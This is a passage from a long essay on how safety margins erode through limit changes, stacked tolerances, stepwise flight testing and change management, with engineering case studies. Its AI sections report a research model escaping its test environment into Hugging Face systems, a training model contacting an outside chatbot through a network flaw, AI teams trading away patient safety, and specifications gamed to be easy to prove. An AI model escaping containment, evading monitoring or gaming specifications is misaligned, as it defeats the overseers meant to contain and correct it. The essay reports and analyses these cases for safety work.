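Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using AI to propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two versions give different answers. Finding these cases would be especially useful to a reviewer, who could look at a list of newly permitted actions instead of two pages of logic.

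But a system that earns rewards for completed proofs may learn to draft specifications that are easy to satisfy. It would then have much the same incentive as an analyst whose supervisor wants a lower risk figure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a rough proxy for harm can work well in ordinary use and then fail once an optimiser exploits it.

Another risk comes from one of their examples, in which AI infers what old software is supposed to do from its code and then builds a verified replacement. If years of small changes have weakened a safeguard in the old code, the AI could mistake the weakened version for the intended one. The replacement would then be proved correct against a specification that includes the weakened safeguard. Reviewers should therefore compare an AI-drafted specification with the original safety requirements as well as with current practice.

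### A procedure for changing a limit

The following rules should apply to the measurements, the world model and the operating conditions as well as to the limit. Otherwise, people who cannot change the limit will have a reason to change one of the others instead.

1. Separate the authority to approve a change from the people who gain by it. Owners and operators can propose changes, but the person who approves them should not depend on the owners for pay, promotion or future business. Silence should count as refusal, so that a regulator cannot approve a change by leaving an email unread. The authority also needs a deadline for its answer. Rasmussen noted that regulators typically took six to ten years to develop detailed rules, and delays like that encourage people to look for a way round.

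2. Require the same standard of evidence to loosen a limit as to tighten it. Staff should be able to tighten one immediately as a precaution, but they should need evidence to make the change permanent. If a proposal affects a measurement, run the old and new methods side by side, as JPMorgan normally did for several months. Then convert the limit so that it allows no more than before. Anyone who also wants a looser limit has to make a separate case for it.

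3. Put an expiry date on every exemption, and make the old limit return automatically along with the old way of measuring. JPMorgan's temporary increase had an end date of 31 January, but the new model arrived the day before and made the old limit easy to meet. For AI systems, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deployment for a fixed period, after which the system shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. An exemption could end in the same way.

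4. Publish a log of every change. Each entry should give the old and new values, the method of measurement, the evidence, the expected financial gain and the names of those who proposed and approved it. Investors could not see JPMorgan's change of model in its April 2012 results, because the bank did not mention it. Rasmussen described a precedent for wider disclosure, in which companies that decide for themselves how to meet a general safety rule must show their documents to regulators, local officials and people at risk, such as workers. If some details would help an attacker, the owner can withhold them and still publish the date, whether the change loosened or tightened the limit, and who approved it.

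## Setting margins when several components run at their own limits

The procedure above protects one limit at a time. Most hazardous systems have many components, each with its own limit and often its own team, and these components share resources such as power, cooling, time or money. Together they can use more of a resource than the system has, even when each component stays within its own limit.

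### Two ways to add tolerances

Suppose three components share a power supply of 28 units. A verifier has proved that none ever uses more than 10. In normal operation, each averages 8 units with a standard deviation of 1, which leaves a tolerance of 2 units between its average and its limit.

Worst-case addition assumes that every component reaches its limit at the same moment. The total is then 30, which exceeds the budget of 28, so an engineer using this method would reject the design or allow each component only a third of the budget, about 9.3 units.

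Root-sum-square addition assumes that the components vary independently, so when one is high, the others are usually ordinary or low. The engineer takes the square root of the sum of the squared tolerances, √(2² + 2² + 2²), which is about 3.5 units instead of 6. Adding this to the average total of 24 gives 27.5, which is within the budget of 28, so the design passes. The total has a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.7, so the budget is 2.3 standard deviations above the average. If the total is normally distributed, it exceeds 28 about 1% of the time.

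The statistical method becomes more attractive as the number of components grows. For *n* equal tolerances of size *t*, worst-case addition gives a margin of *nt*, while root-sum-square addition gives √*n* × *t*. With 100 components, the root-sum-square margin is a tenth of the worst-case margin, and the owner who chose the larger one would pay for extra capacity and hardly ever use it.

Suppose someone optimises each component for output. Each component will tend to settle near its limit, say at 9.8 units, for the reasons given earlier.

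| | As designed | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Average use of each component | 8 | 9.8 |
| Components over their limit of 10 | None | None |
| Root-sum-square total, using the original averages | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Actual average total | 24 | 29.4 |
| Share of the time that the total exceeds 28 | About 1% | 100% |

An engineer who measured the averages again would see the problem immediately, but nothing prompts a new measurement because every component still passes its own check.

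Optimisation also removes the independence that the statistical method relied on. The variance of a total is the sum of the separate variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. Root-sum-square addition leaves out the covariances because they are zero when components vary independently. Suppose that each component runs at 9.8 only on the busiest 10% of days and at 8 otherwise. Two components at 9.8 and one at 8 use 27.6 units, which is within the budget, so the total exceeds it only when all three peak together. This happens on one day in 1,000 if their busy days are unrelated, but on one day in ten if the same surge in demand drives all three optimisers to their limits. Each component's own record looks the same in both cases, so inspecting the components separately would not reveal the difference.

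### Nuclear plants that met every requirement

In 1998, a committee of nuclear regulators identified the possible erosion of safety margins as a research topic. Specialists from 15 countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency later took it up in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007). Plant owners were raising the power of their reactors, running them for longer than planned and extracting more energy from their fuel. Some experts feared that such changes could use up the original margins even if the plant still met every regulatory requirement. They also thought that the combined effect of several changes could be larger than the sum of their separate effects.

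In a simplified cooling circuit, the coolant's temperature rise is proportional to the heat it collects divided by its flow rate. Adding 20% more heat increases the rise by 20%, and cutting the flow by 20% increases it by 25%. A reviewer who added those results would expect 45%, but the two changes together increase the rise by 50%.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency traced part of the difficulty to how regulators define margins. Regulators set acceptance limits well short of the point of damage, then check them in selected accident scenarios. Each margin applies to one scenario, so its contribution to the safety of the whole plant is hard to judge, especially after several modifications at once. The agency's specialists proposed calculating the margin in a much wider range of accident sequences and combining the results into a measure of risk for the plant. The study began with a concern about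 what could happen, so it is better evidence that separate checks can miss lost margin than that any particular plant had lost it.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost their electricity supply at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, after a collapse that took about 90 seconds. A panel of 49 experts published its final report in March 2026. *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the report by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the blackout as the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage. The panel found no single root cause, but one factor it identified was a low margin between two limits.

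Spain's rules let the voltage on its 400-kilovolt (kV) grid reach 435 kV on occasion, whereas Portugal's upper limit was 420 kV. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, generators in Spain had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. Above that, their protective equipment could disconnect them. The margin between the highest permitted grid voltage and the voltage above which a generator could disconnect was therefore only zero or 5 kV. Under Portugal's limit, it would have been 15 or 20 kV.

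The gap mattered because many generators were also helping to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without doing useful work. When a generator disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, the voltage rose further, and more generators disconnected. The grid lost 355 megawatts (MW) near Granada at 12:32:57, another 727 MW near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW across several provinces in the two seconds after that.

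The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the operators' standard check that morning had shown the grid to be "N-1 secure", meaning that it could survive the loss of any one element. But rising voltage affected many generators at once, so the loss of one made the loss of the next more likely.

However, some of the parts involved were not compliant. Some generators had protection set to trip below the required voltage, and Digital Substation counts at least ten disconnections that broke the rules. Several conventional power stations gave less voltage support than they should have, and operators had to connect some voltage-lowering equipment by hand, which was too slow. The 435 kV limit came from a 1998 grid code, so it had not been loosened recently. Still, the panel's simulations support the case for a shared margin, because they showed that more spare capacity to absorb reactive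 power could have prevented the cascade.

There had also been warnings. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, observed that voltages in Spain had repeatedly exceeded their limits and that overvoltage protection had often disconnected generators and customers.

### Teams of AI agents

A group of AI agents can lose track of a shared requirement too. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend an average of at most $1,000 per patient.

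The researchers made these goals incompatible. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient, averaged over all 100. The budget would pay to treat only 14 patients, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. More capable models did not always have wider gaps. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

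Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group leave a problem to one another. They had another model read the agents' transcripts and found that teams tested the assembled software less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they noticed. Across all the models, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4 after the analysis accounted for those behaviours. The link was weaker in the news task.

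Reviews of each coder's module did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the whole system's safety. The best remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety document for everyone. Together, these changes increased the share of sepsis cases caught by 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team.

These experiments suggest why a team might fail to notice that its margins had stacked. The problem appears only in the assembled system, which the agents seldom tested. The experiments do not measure stacked margins, because no module had a verified limit. All the models came from one company, so the size of the effect in other companies' models is unknown.

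*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes closer to the worked example because its agents drew on a shared resource. In one of its four environments, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent with a queue of jobs to run overnight. The jobs needed more computing than the shared budget could supply. In one scenario, they needed 288 million tokens (the units of text a language model produces), but the budget was 100 million.

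With Claude Opus 5, a single coordinator acting for everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. Lower-scoring teams tended to have low participation, start late and spend on jobs that never finished. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved the Claude teams' scores at every team size.

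This result shows that agents can manage a shared budget badly even when they can talk to each other about it. But these agents' demands exceeded the budget from the start, and the damage was wasted computing, so the result is not evidence that compliant components will together break a safety limit.

Copies of one model may also fail to vary independently. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical prompts chose between two services without seeing one another's choices. Eight could have finished their jobs if the group had split up, but shared news that one service had recovered could lead all nine to choose it and leave the other idle. The same uniformity could instead cause an overload if the agents were deciding how much power to draw from one supply.

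### Protecting the total

The simplest protection is a central reserve, a part of the budget that no component may use. In the worked example, limits of 9 units each would leave 1 unit in reserve for errors and surprises.

The size of the margin depends on whether the meter errors have a common cause. Suppose three components each run at 9 units according to their meters, and each meter has an error with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the errors are independent, the true total exceeds 28 about 3% of the time. If all three meters drift together because they came from the same faulty batch, it exceeds 28 about 13% of the time. A sensible rule is to use worst-case addition for anything an optimiser can choose, and root-sum-square addition only for independent errors it cannot influence.

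Spain has been enlarging its shared capacity to control voltage. Acosta (2026), in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*, reports that the grid operator had enabled 15 gigawatts of renewable plant to help, out of 32.5 gigawatts that could.

A second option is to write a contract for each component, stating what it guarantees and what it assumes about the others. For example, one component might guarantee to use at most 10 units and assume that the other two together use at most 18. If those two guarantee at most 10 each, they could use 20 together, and an engineer could find the conflict on paper before switching the system on. Limits of 10, 9 and 9 would resolve it.

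The same comparison would have exposed the narrow gap between Spain's two voltage limits. It could also have revealed that the generators would stay connected if the voltage stayed down, which in turn depended on enough generators staying connected. Two conditions that depend on each other in this way can hold for years and then fail together after one disturbance, so at least one needs a margin that does not depend on the other.

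A contract is useful only if it covers everyone who matters and they keep it. The Iberian panel recommended that grid operators verify generators' protection settings, and found that rooftop solar systems, which operators mostly could not monitor, had also disconnected. Software can enforce some assumptions directly. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' environments, agents placed group orders before reading messages from the other users' agents. The researchers reran failed attempts with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read the messages. With the check, Opus 5 respected the request it had previously ignored in 73% of reruns, compared with 46% without it.

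Finally, engineers can test the whole system with every component at its limit at once. Tests that sample ordinary operation are a poor substitute because they rarely produce this combination. In the original design, each component exceeds 9.5 units about 7% of the time, so all three exceed it together in only about one random test in 3,400. After optimisation, all three always exceed it. If the combination is too dangerous to create, engineers can simulate it or connect the real controllers to a simulated plant.

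The worst case can include components running at their low limits. Lightly loaded power lines helped push up the voltage in Spain, so testers need to try low limits as well as high ones. Twenty components that each have a high and a low limit give about a million combinations, so engineers will have to use a model to choose the most dangerous ones.

Recovery also needs a test of the whole system. Several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish grid failed after the blackout, and the panel recommended realistic restart tests every three years. Seven months after the panel's report, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reported the regulator's warning that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process.

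## Extending an operating limit by stepwise test

Sometimes a limit really is too strict, and people need a way to move it outward without drifting. Flight testers have one, called envelope expansion. A new aircraft starts with a small approved range of speeds and altitudes, and its testers enlarge that range in a planned order:

1. Engineers predict how the aircraft will behave at the next test point, using calculations, wind-tunnel models and vibration tests on the ground.
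2. The crew begins with a benign point, well inside the range that the engineers believe is safe.
3. The engineers compare the measurements with their prediction.
4. If the two agree, the engineers clear the next point. If not, they find out why before anyone goes further.
5. The crew stops if a measurement reaches a value that everyone agreed on before the flight.

In stepwise testing, unlike in the shuttle programme, a safe return is not enough to justify continuing, because an aircraft can land safely after behaving in a way nobody predicted.

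### Tracking flutter

Flutter is a self-reinforcing vibration that can destroy an aircraft. It occurs when the airflow feeds energy into a wing or tail faster than the structure can lose it. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995), a NASA review, traces the first recorded case to a bomber in 1916. Pilots at the time flew a new aircraft to its maximum speed to see whether it was stable. In 1935, the German engineer von Schlippe introduced a stepwise method. He shook the aircraft at one speed after another and plotted how strongly it responded, since a sharp rise meant flutter was near. The method worked on several aircraft, but in 1938 a Junkers JU90 fluttered and crashed, probably because the shaking equipment and instruments were inadequate.

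Engineers now usually track damping, a measure of how quickly a vibration dies away. They disturb the aircraft with a sharp movement of the controls or a small vibrating vane, and sensors record the response. If the damping ratio is *ζ*, each swing is about e^(−2π*ζ*) times as large as the one before. At 6% damping, each swing is 69% as large as the last. At zero, the vibration never dies away, and at −1% each swing is 6.5% larger than the last. At −1%, the swings of a wing that vibrates five times a second would double in size in just over two seconds.

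Suppose engineers measure damping of 6% at 200 knots, 5% at 250 and 4% at 300. A straight line through these points reaches zero at 500 knots. But measurement errors of only half a percentage point can change that estimate greatly. The line would reach zero at 417 knots if the true values were 6.5%, 5% and 3.5%, and at 750 knots if they were 5.5%, 5% and 4.5%.

That uncertainty could decide whether the aircraft is acceptable. Under section 25.629 of the US airworthiness rules, and its European counterpart, a large aeroplane must be free of flutter at speeds up to 15% beyond its design dive speed, the highest speed used in designing its structure. With a design dive speed of 400 knots, this means 460 knots. Test crews demonstrate adequate damping only up to the dive speed set for flight tests, and show that it does not fall sharply on the way there. Showing that the aeroplane is free of flutter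 beyond that speed depends on analysis.

### Why the steps shrink

Damping does not always change linearly with speed. A wing can bend and twist, and each motion has its own frequency, which changes with speed. If the two frequencies come close together, the motions can couple and draw energy from the air, and damping may drop sharply. Kehoe describes a KC-135 on which two vibrations, at 2.6 and 3.0 hertz, coupled as speed rose. Damping fell gradually enough for the crew to stop in time. On other aircraft, stability can disappear within a few knots, and Kehoe doubted that the methods of the time would give adequate warning.

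In the example above, suppose coupling begins at 350 knots, where damping is 3%, and damping then falls by one percentage point every 10 knots, reaching zero at 380 knots instead of 500. A crew taking 50-knot steps would go from 350 knots to 400, past the point of flutter. If they took a 10-knot step instead, they would measure 2% damping at 360 knots, rather than the 2.8% expected from the straight line, and could stop there.

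Engineers can choose the size of each step by assuming the fastest plausible fall in damping. Suppose damping must stay above 1% and can fall by no more than 0.1 points per knot. If it measures 6% at 200 knots, the crew has 5 points to spare and can safely add 50 knots. If it measures 5% at 250 knots, the crew can add 40, and if it measures 4.2% at 290 knots, only 32. The steps shrink because less damping remains above the limit. This makes testing slow, and clearing the basic flight envelope of the F-14 fighter took 489 vibration sweeps. NASA Tech Briefs' *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter-Prediction Methods* (2003) recommends relying heavily on flight data for the final prediction at high-speed points.

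A test can also be uneventful because the disturbance was too weak to reveal a fault, and such a test is not useful evidence of safety. In 1986, a Transavia PL12 passed flutter tests in which control movements and ordinary turbulence disturbed the aircraft. On a later flight in rough weather, its rudder and tail boom oscillated violently. In a 1950s test, small rockets set off flutter at 5 knots below a speed at which rudder movements had not.

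### The Gulfstream G650 accident

A stepwise test programme can fail if the company ignores what it measures. On 2 April 2011, a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed at Roswell, New Mexico, during a test takeoff with one engine at reduced power, killing two pilots and two flight-test engineers. In its 2012 accident report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the aircraft had stalled close to the ground, meaning its wing met the air at too steep an angle and lost lift.

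Gulfstream had guaranteed that the G650 could take off from a 6,000-foot runway. To do so, the aircraft had to meet a target for its takeoff safety speed, the speed it reaches by a height of 35 feet with one engine out. In test after test, it was going faster than the target at that height. The target was too low because Gulfstream had calculated it from a flawed assumption, and a proper simulation could have shown that no pilot would achieve it. The team changed how pilots raised the nose and made increasingly aggressive attempts to hit the target instead of looking for the cause.

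Measurements had also differed from predictions when the aircraft rolled unexpectedly during takeoff tests in November 2010 and March 2011. Gulfstream attributed the first roll to the pilot raising the nose too far, and the NTSB called the review of both events superficial. A full analysis could have shown that the wing stalled near the ground at a lower angle of attack than the engineers had predicted. The cockpit's stall warning relied on the same prediction, so on the day of the accident the crew got no warning before the wing stalled.

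The company wanted certification by the third quarter of 2011. The NTSB concluded that this schedule, combined with weak technical oversight, made people reluctant to challenge assumptions or point out odd behaviour that might slow the programme. Rasmussen's cost gradient therefore acted on the testers as well. The procedure at the start of this section would have stopped the flights twice, once for the speeds and once for the rolls. Those stops would have taken some time, but the accident caused a longer delay, and the G650 was not certified until September 2012.

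### Algorithms that enlarge a safe region

Software can also extend a limit by stepwise test. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in 2015, searches for a machine's best settings without trying unsafe ones. It starts from a few settings already known to be safe. After each test, it updates a statistical model called a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate and a range of uncertainty for every setting.

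For the aircraft, SafeOpt would clear a new speed *v*′ if some speed *v* that it had already cleared satisfied

*l*(*v*) − *L*|*v*′ − *v*| ≥ *h*

*l*(*v*) is a cautious lower estimate of the damping at *v*, *L* is the fastest rate at which damping can fall, and *h* is the lowest damping allowed. This calculation is the same as the one that produced steps of 50, 40 and 32 knots, but adds an allowance for measurement error. SafeOpt tests the cleared settings that might perform best or might allow it to clear more, starting with the one with the most uncertain estimate.

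The designers proved that SafeOpt avoids every unsafe setting with a high probability chosen in advance. The proof assumes that *L* is correct and that the safety measure varies smoothly enough for the statistical model to describe it. Suppose an engineer sets *L* at 0.1 points per knot, but damping actually falls by 0.3 points per knot above 350 knots. If damping is 3% at 350 knots, the algorithm would clear 370 knots, where the true damping is −3%. Earlier measurements might not have revealed the mistake, because the crew had not yet flown at speeds where the curve is steep.

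Fiedler, Menn and colleagues argued in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that practical uses of SafeOpt often replace the uncertainty ranges in the proof with rules of thumb, which removes the safety guarantee. They also proposed a version that needs only a bound on the rate of change, which engineers are more likely to know.

Ma and colleagues use conformal prediction to avoid assumptions about smoothness. They train a controller to increase the number of future steps for which they can verify its safety. But standard conformal prediction requires new errors to resemble old ones, which is hard to meet in envelope expansion because each test is at a higher speed than the last. A margin based on errors at 200 to 300 knots could be much too small at 350.

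### OpenAI's stages and its halt system

In July 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped its isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI then tightened its requirements for training, testing and release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides the process into three stages. A model can enter the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

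| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | On isolated computers with no internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | In real work, with access to the internet, staff messages, source code and company infrastructure | Training the model to behave as intended, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Release | In the hands of the public and other organisations | Training, automatic filters and later investigation of misuse |

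Before its staff use a model, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work. Its reviewers check the alarms raised during staff use for changes in the model's behaviour. Before release, OpenAI runs further tests, and outside organisations test the most capable models.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system fails. The system acts on the computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in a program.

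The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to decide. On 20 September 2026, a model in training used a flaw in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job, 日本時事新聞 reports. A faster switch would have saved little of that time if most of it was spent deciding. OpenAI now has a stopping rule agreed in advance, like the damping value at which a test crew turns back, and stops a job automatically if it detects that a research model has reached the internet.

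Other decisions at the company resemble envelope expansion. In August, it kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller runs tested the model's behaviour and the safeguards, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had reported that limited staff use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access and used those failures to design new tests. The limited use exposed the problem before the public had the model, but the tests used to approve it were not demanding enough, much like those on the Transavia.

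### Release by default or on evidence

Companies that use the same stages and tests can follow opposite rules when the results are unclear. Under release by default, a model advances unless someone shows that it is dangerous. Barkett and colleagues recommend that it advance only on affirmative evidence of safety, and that the people who can halt it be independent of those who want to release it. They think release by default repeats the reversed burden of proof that preceded the Challenger launch.

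Suppose a company considers 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Its tests clearly identify 6 of the dangerous ones and clearly pass 70 of the safe ones. The results for the other 24 are inconclusive, and 4 of those models are dangerous. If the company releases every model not shown to be dangerous, it releases 94, including those 4. Releasing only the 70 that clearly passed would hold back the 4 dangerous models, but also 20 safe ones. Delaying five safe models for each dangerous one is a real drawback, and competitors may not wait. The delay is justified when the harm would be severe or hard to reverse, and better tests would delay fewer safe models because fewer results would be inconclusive.

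OpenAI's reviews seem closer to the second rule, since a model must pass one to advance. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that companies should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But the company designs and conducts most of its own reviews. A safety committee on the board of its nonprofit foundation oversees them and can halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). This is modest evidence that the committee can halt releases in practice. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew what the committee had seen and whether the company had wanted to go ahead.

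### Conditions without a single axis

The method only partly transfers to AI systems because their operating conditions have no single axis like airspeed. Aircraft testers can arrange most of their test points by speed and altitude, and ten values of each give 100 combinations. An AI model's behaviour may depend on the task, the language, the tools it can use, its permissions, the length of the job and the number of other agents involved. Ten values of each of these six conditions give a million combinations. It is also unclear how to measure the distance between two tasks, such as booking a train and editing a company's source code, so testers cannot set a value for *L* or be sure that a step is small.

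OpenAI's stages show the difficulty of stepwise testing. Moving a model from research to staff use is a large step, since the model gains access to the internet, staff messages, source code and company infrastructure all at once. The stages are also not strictly in order of difficulty. Researchers sometimes use models in more demanding ways than the public will, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

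Testers can still apply part of the method by changing one condition at a time. A company could first let 20 employees use a model that can read files but not change them. Before letting the model change files, the company would write down how often it expected the model to exceed its instructions and the rate at which it would stop. It could then increase the number of users and the length of tasks separately, and test combinations of conditions that seem likely to interact, such as long tasks with permission to change files. It should take smaller steps where a mistake is hard to undo, because withdrawing a model's access does not recover data the model has already sent out.

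## Reviewing changes one by one and in total

People make most changes to a working system, such as replacing a pump, switching suppliers or rewriting a shift rota, without meaning to test its limits. Chemical plants and refineries review and authorise such changes beforehand through a procedure called management of change. Reviewers usually judge each change separately, so a plant can pass every review and still lose most of its safety margin.

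### The bypass at Flixborough

On 1 June 1974, an explosion destroyed the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough in England and killed 28 people. To make a raw material for nylon, the plant passed hot cyclohexane, a liquid about as dangerous as petrol, under pressure through six reactors, each 14 inches lower than the one before. *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), the court of inquiry's report, traces the disaster to a leak that staff found in the fifth reactor on 27 March. The next morning they found a crack about six feet long. Managers met that day and decided to remove the reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe, and restart.

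They treated the connection as routine plumbing. The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Engineers checked that it could carry the flow and would withstand the pressure if it were straight. But the reactors stood at different heights, so the pipe was not straight. It hung between two flexible bellows, and the pressure pushed on them with a force of about 38 tonnes. Nobody calculated whether the assembly could take that force or consulted the bellows manufacturer's guide, which warned against this arrangement. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The works engineer had left earlier in the year, the company had not filled the post, and none of the senior managers was a mechanical engineer.

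The plant then ran for almost two months without obvious problems. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, calculations for the inquiry showed that the bellows would probably fail at 10.3 to 10.4 bar, but the safety valves opened only at 11 bar. The bypass had therefore undone a safeguard that other people relied on. At least one technician would let the pressure rise slightly above normal during start-up and then release the excess. The Department of Employment report stresses that this was safe in the original plant, because the valves would have released any serious overpressure. On the day of the explosion, conditions were more severe than any the bypass had been exposed to before, but no worse than careful operators could be expected to allow.

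The crack also resulted from an earlier fix. Staff had sprayed cooling water on a small leak to dilute it, and nitrates in the water had cracked the reactor's steel. In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, from the same anniversary series, Mundy questions whether even a formal review would have caught this. The review might have needed both a chemist who knew what was in the water and an engineer who knew how the steel could corrode.

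### What the US rule requires

The inquiry recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain modifications to the same standard as the original plant. In the United States, management of change is now a legal duty for plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. The rule is paragraph (l) of 29 CFR 1910.119, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces. As of August 2026, the text in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires a written procedure for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect the process. Before any such change, the employer has to consider:

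- its technical basis
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes it requires to operating procedures
- how long it will last
- who must authorise it

The employer must also train affected workers before the changed process starts, and update the plant's safety information and procedures.

None of the five items covers the effects of earlier changes. The rule does require a team to revalidate the plant's hazard analysis at least every five years, to make sure that it is "consistent with the current process". That is the natural time to review the changes in total, but a team can update the analysis to match the plant without considering how much the plant has changed.

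The rule is unlikely to change soon. According to the law firm Orr & Reno (2026), OSHA's July 2026 agenda lists its revision of the process safety standard as a long-term action, meaning OSHA expects to take no new regulatory step within 12 months.

### How changes escape review

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. This is sensible, since reviewing every identical bolt would take too much of a plant's time. But the exemption is safe only if the specification covers every property that matters. If it gives a gasket's size and pressure rating but not its material, a mechanic can follow the specification and still fit a gasket that the process fluid will dissolve. Calling a change a replacement in kind also avoids the work of a review, so people in a hurry have a reason to apply the label too loosely.

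Temporary changes can outlast their purpose. AIChE (2012), the American chemical engineers' institute, describes a plant that installed temporary piping and a pressure instrument on a pump's suction line because filters kept plugging. Staff fixed the cause of the plugging but never removed the installation. Nobody had reviewed it as a change, and people may have forgotten to inspect and maintain it. Mundy recommends giving each temporary change a due date and counting the overdue ones, along with permanent changes that still have unfinished paperwork or other actions six months later.

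Urgent changes are harder to control because plants often run day and night, while specialists may be absent at weekends. Some companies allow a shortened review in an emergency, followed by a full one at the first opportunity. That seems reasonable as long as someone competent is always on duty and the later review can reverse the change. A slow procedure is also dangerous because it delays safety improvements and tempts people to bypass it.

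### Texas City

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 shows how changes of different kinds can combine. Operators overfilled a tower during start-up, and flammable liquid escaped through a blowdown drum, a vessel whose stack opened directly to the air. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate, described the history behind the accident in its 2007 report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire*.

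In 1997 the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, replaced the old drum with an identical system instead of a safer design. Cost cuts later helped shrink the central training department from 28 people to eight. On the day of the accident, one control-room operator was running three process units. BP had put trailers near the drum for contractors working on another unit, and everyone who died was in or near those trailers.

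Each decision looks more defensible on its own. A drum that vents to the air is less dangerous when nobody works beside it, and trailers near the drum are safer if it never overflows. A small control room staff may cope until a start-up goes wrong. A reviewer who judged any one of these changes assuming the other safeguards were sound would have underestimated the danger. An identical drum could also pass as a replacement in kind even though its surroundings had changed.

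The board found that the refinery did not effectively assess changes to people, policies or the organisation that could affect safety. It asked OSHA to amend the rule to cover mergers, staffing changes and budget cuts that could affect safety. OSHA has not done so, but in *Management of Organizational Change* its enforcement director, Fairfax (2009), told regional administrators that the existing rule covers some of these changes. For example, a plant that tests its equipment less often because of a budget cut has changed a maintenance procedure and must review that change.

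Under this interpretation, an employer could cut a plant's maintenance staff by a third, keep every inspection interval in the written procedures, and argue that no review is due because no procedure has changed, even though the remaining staff would have to hurry. Mundy reports that companies still do not review organisational changes consistently, partly because employees can leave at any time and some kinds of competence are hard to measure.

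### Counting the total at nuclear plants

US nuclear regulation comes closer to reviewing changes in total. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a plant's owner needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a change only if it would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident, or if it fails any of several other tests. Each change is compared with the plant's safety analysis report as updated, so earlier changes become part of the baseline.

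The Nuclear Energy Institute's guideline NEI 96-07, which the NRC has endorsed, shows how a series of small changes can use up most of a margin. It treats an increase in the calculated radiation dose from an accident as minimal if the increase takes no more than 10% of the remaining gap to the regulatory limit. Suppose the dose starts 10 units below the limit. The first change can use 1 unit, the second 0.9 and the third 0.81. After 15 such changes, the gap is 10 × 0.9^15, or about 2.1 units, so the owner has used 79% of the margin through minimal changes alone. The guideline also has a second ceiling on the dose, which may stop the sequence sooner.

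For changes that do need approval, owners can submit a calculation of the added risk. The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that would seriously damage a reactor's core. The thresholds below come from *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, the current version of the NRC's guide to such decisions, issued in January 2018.

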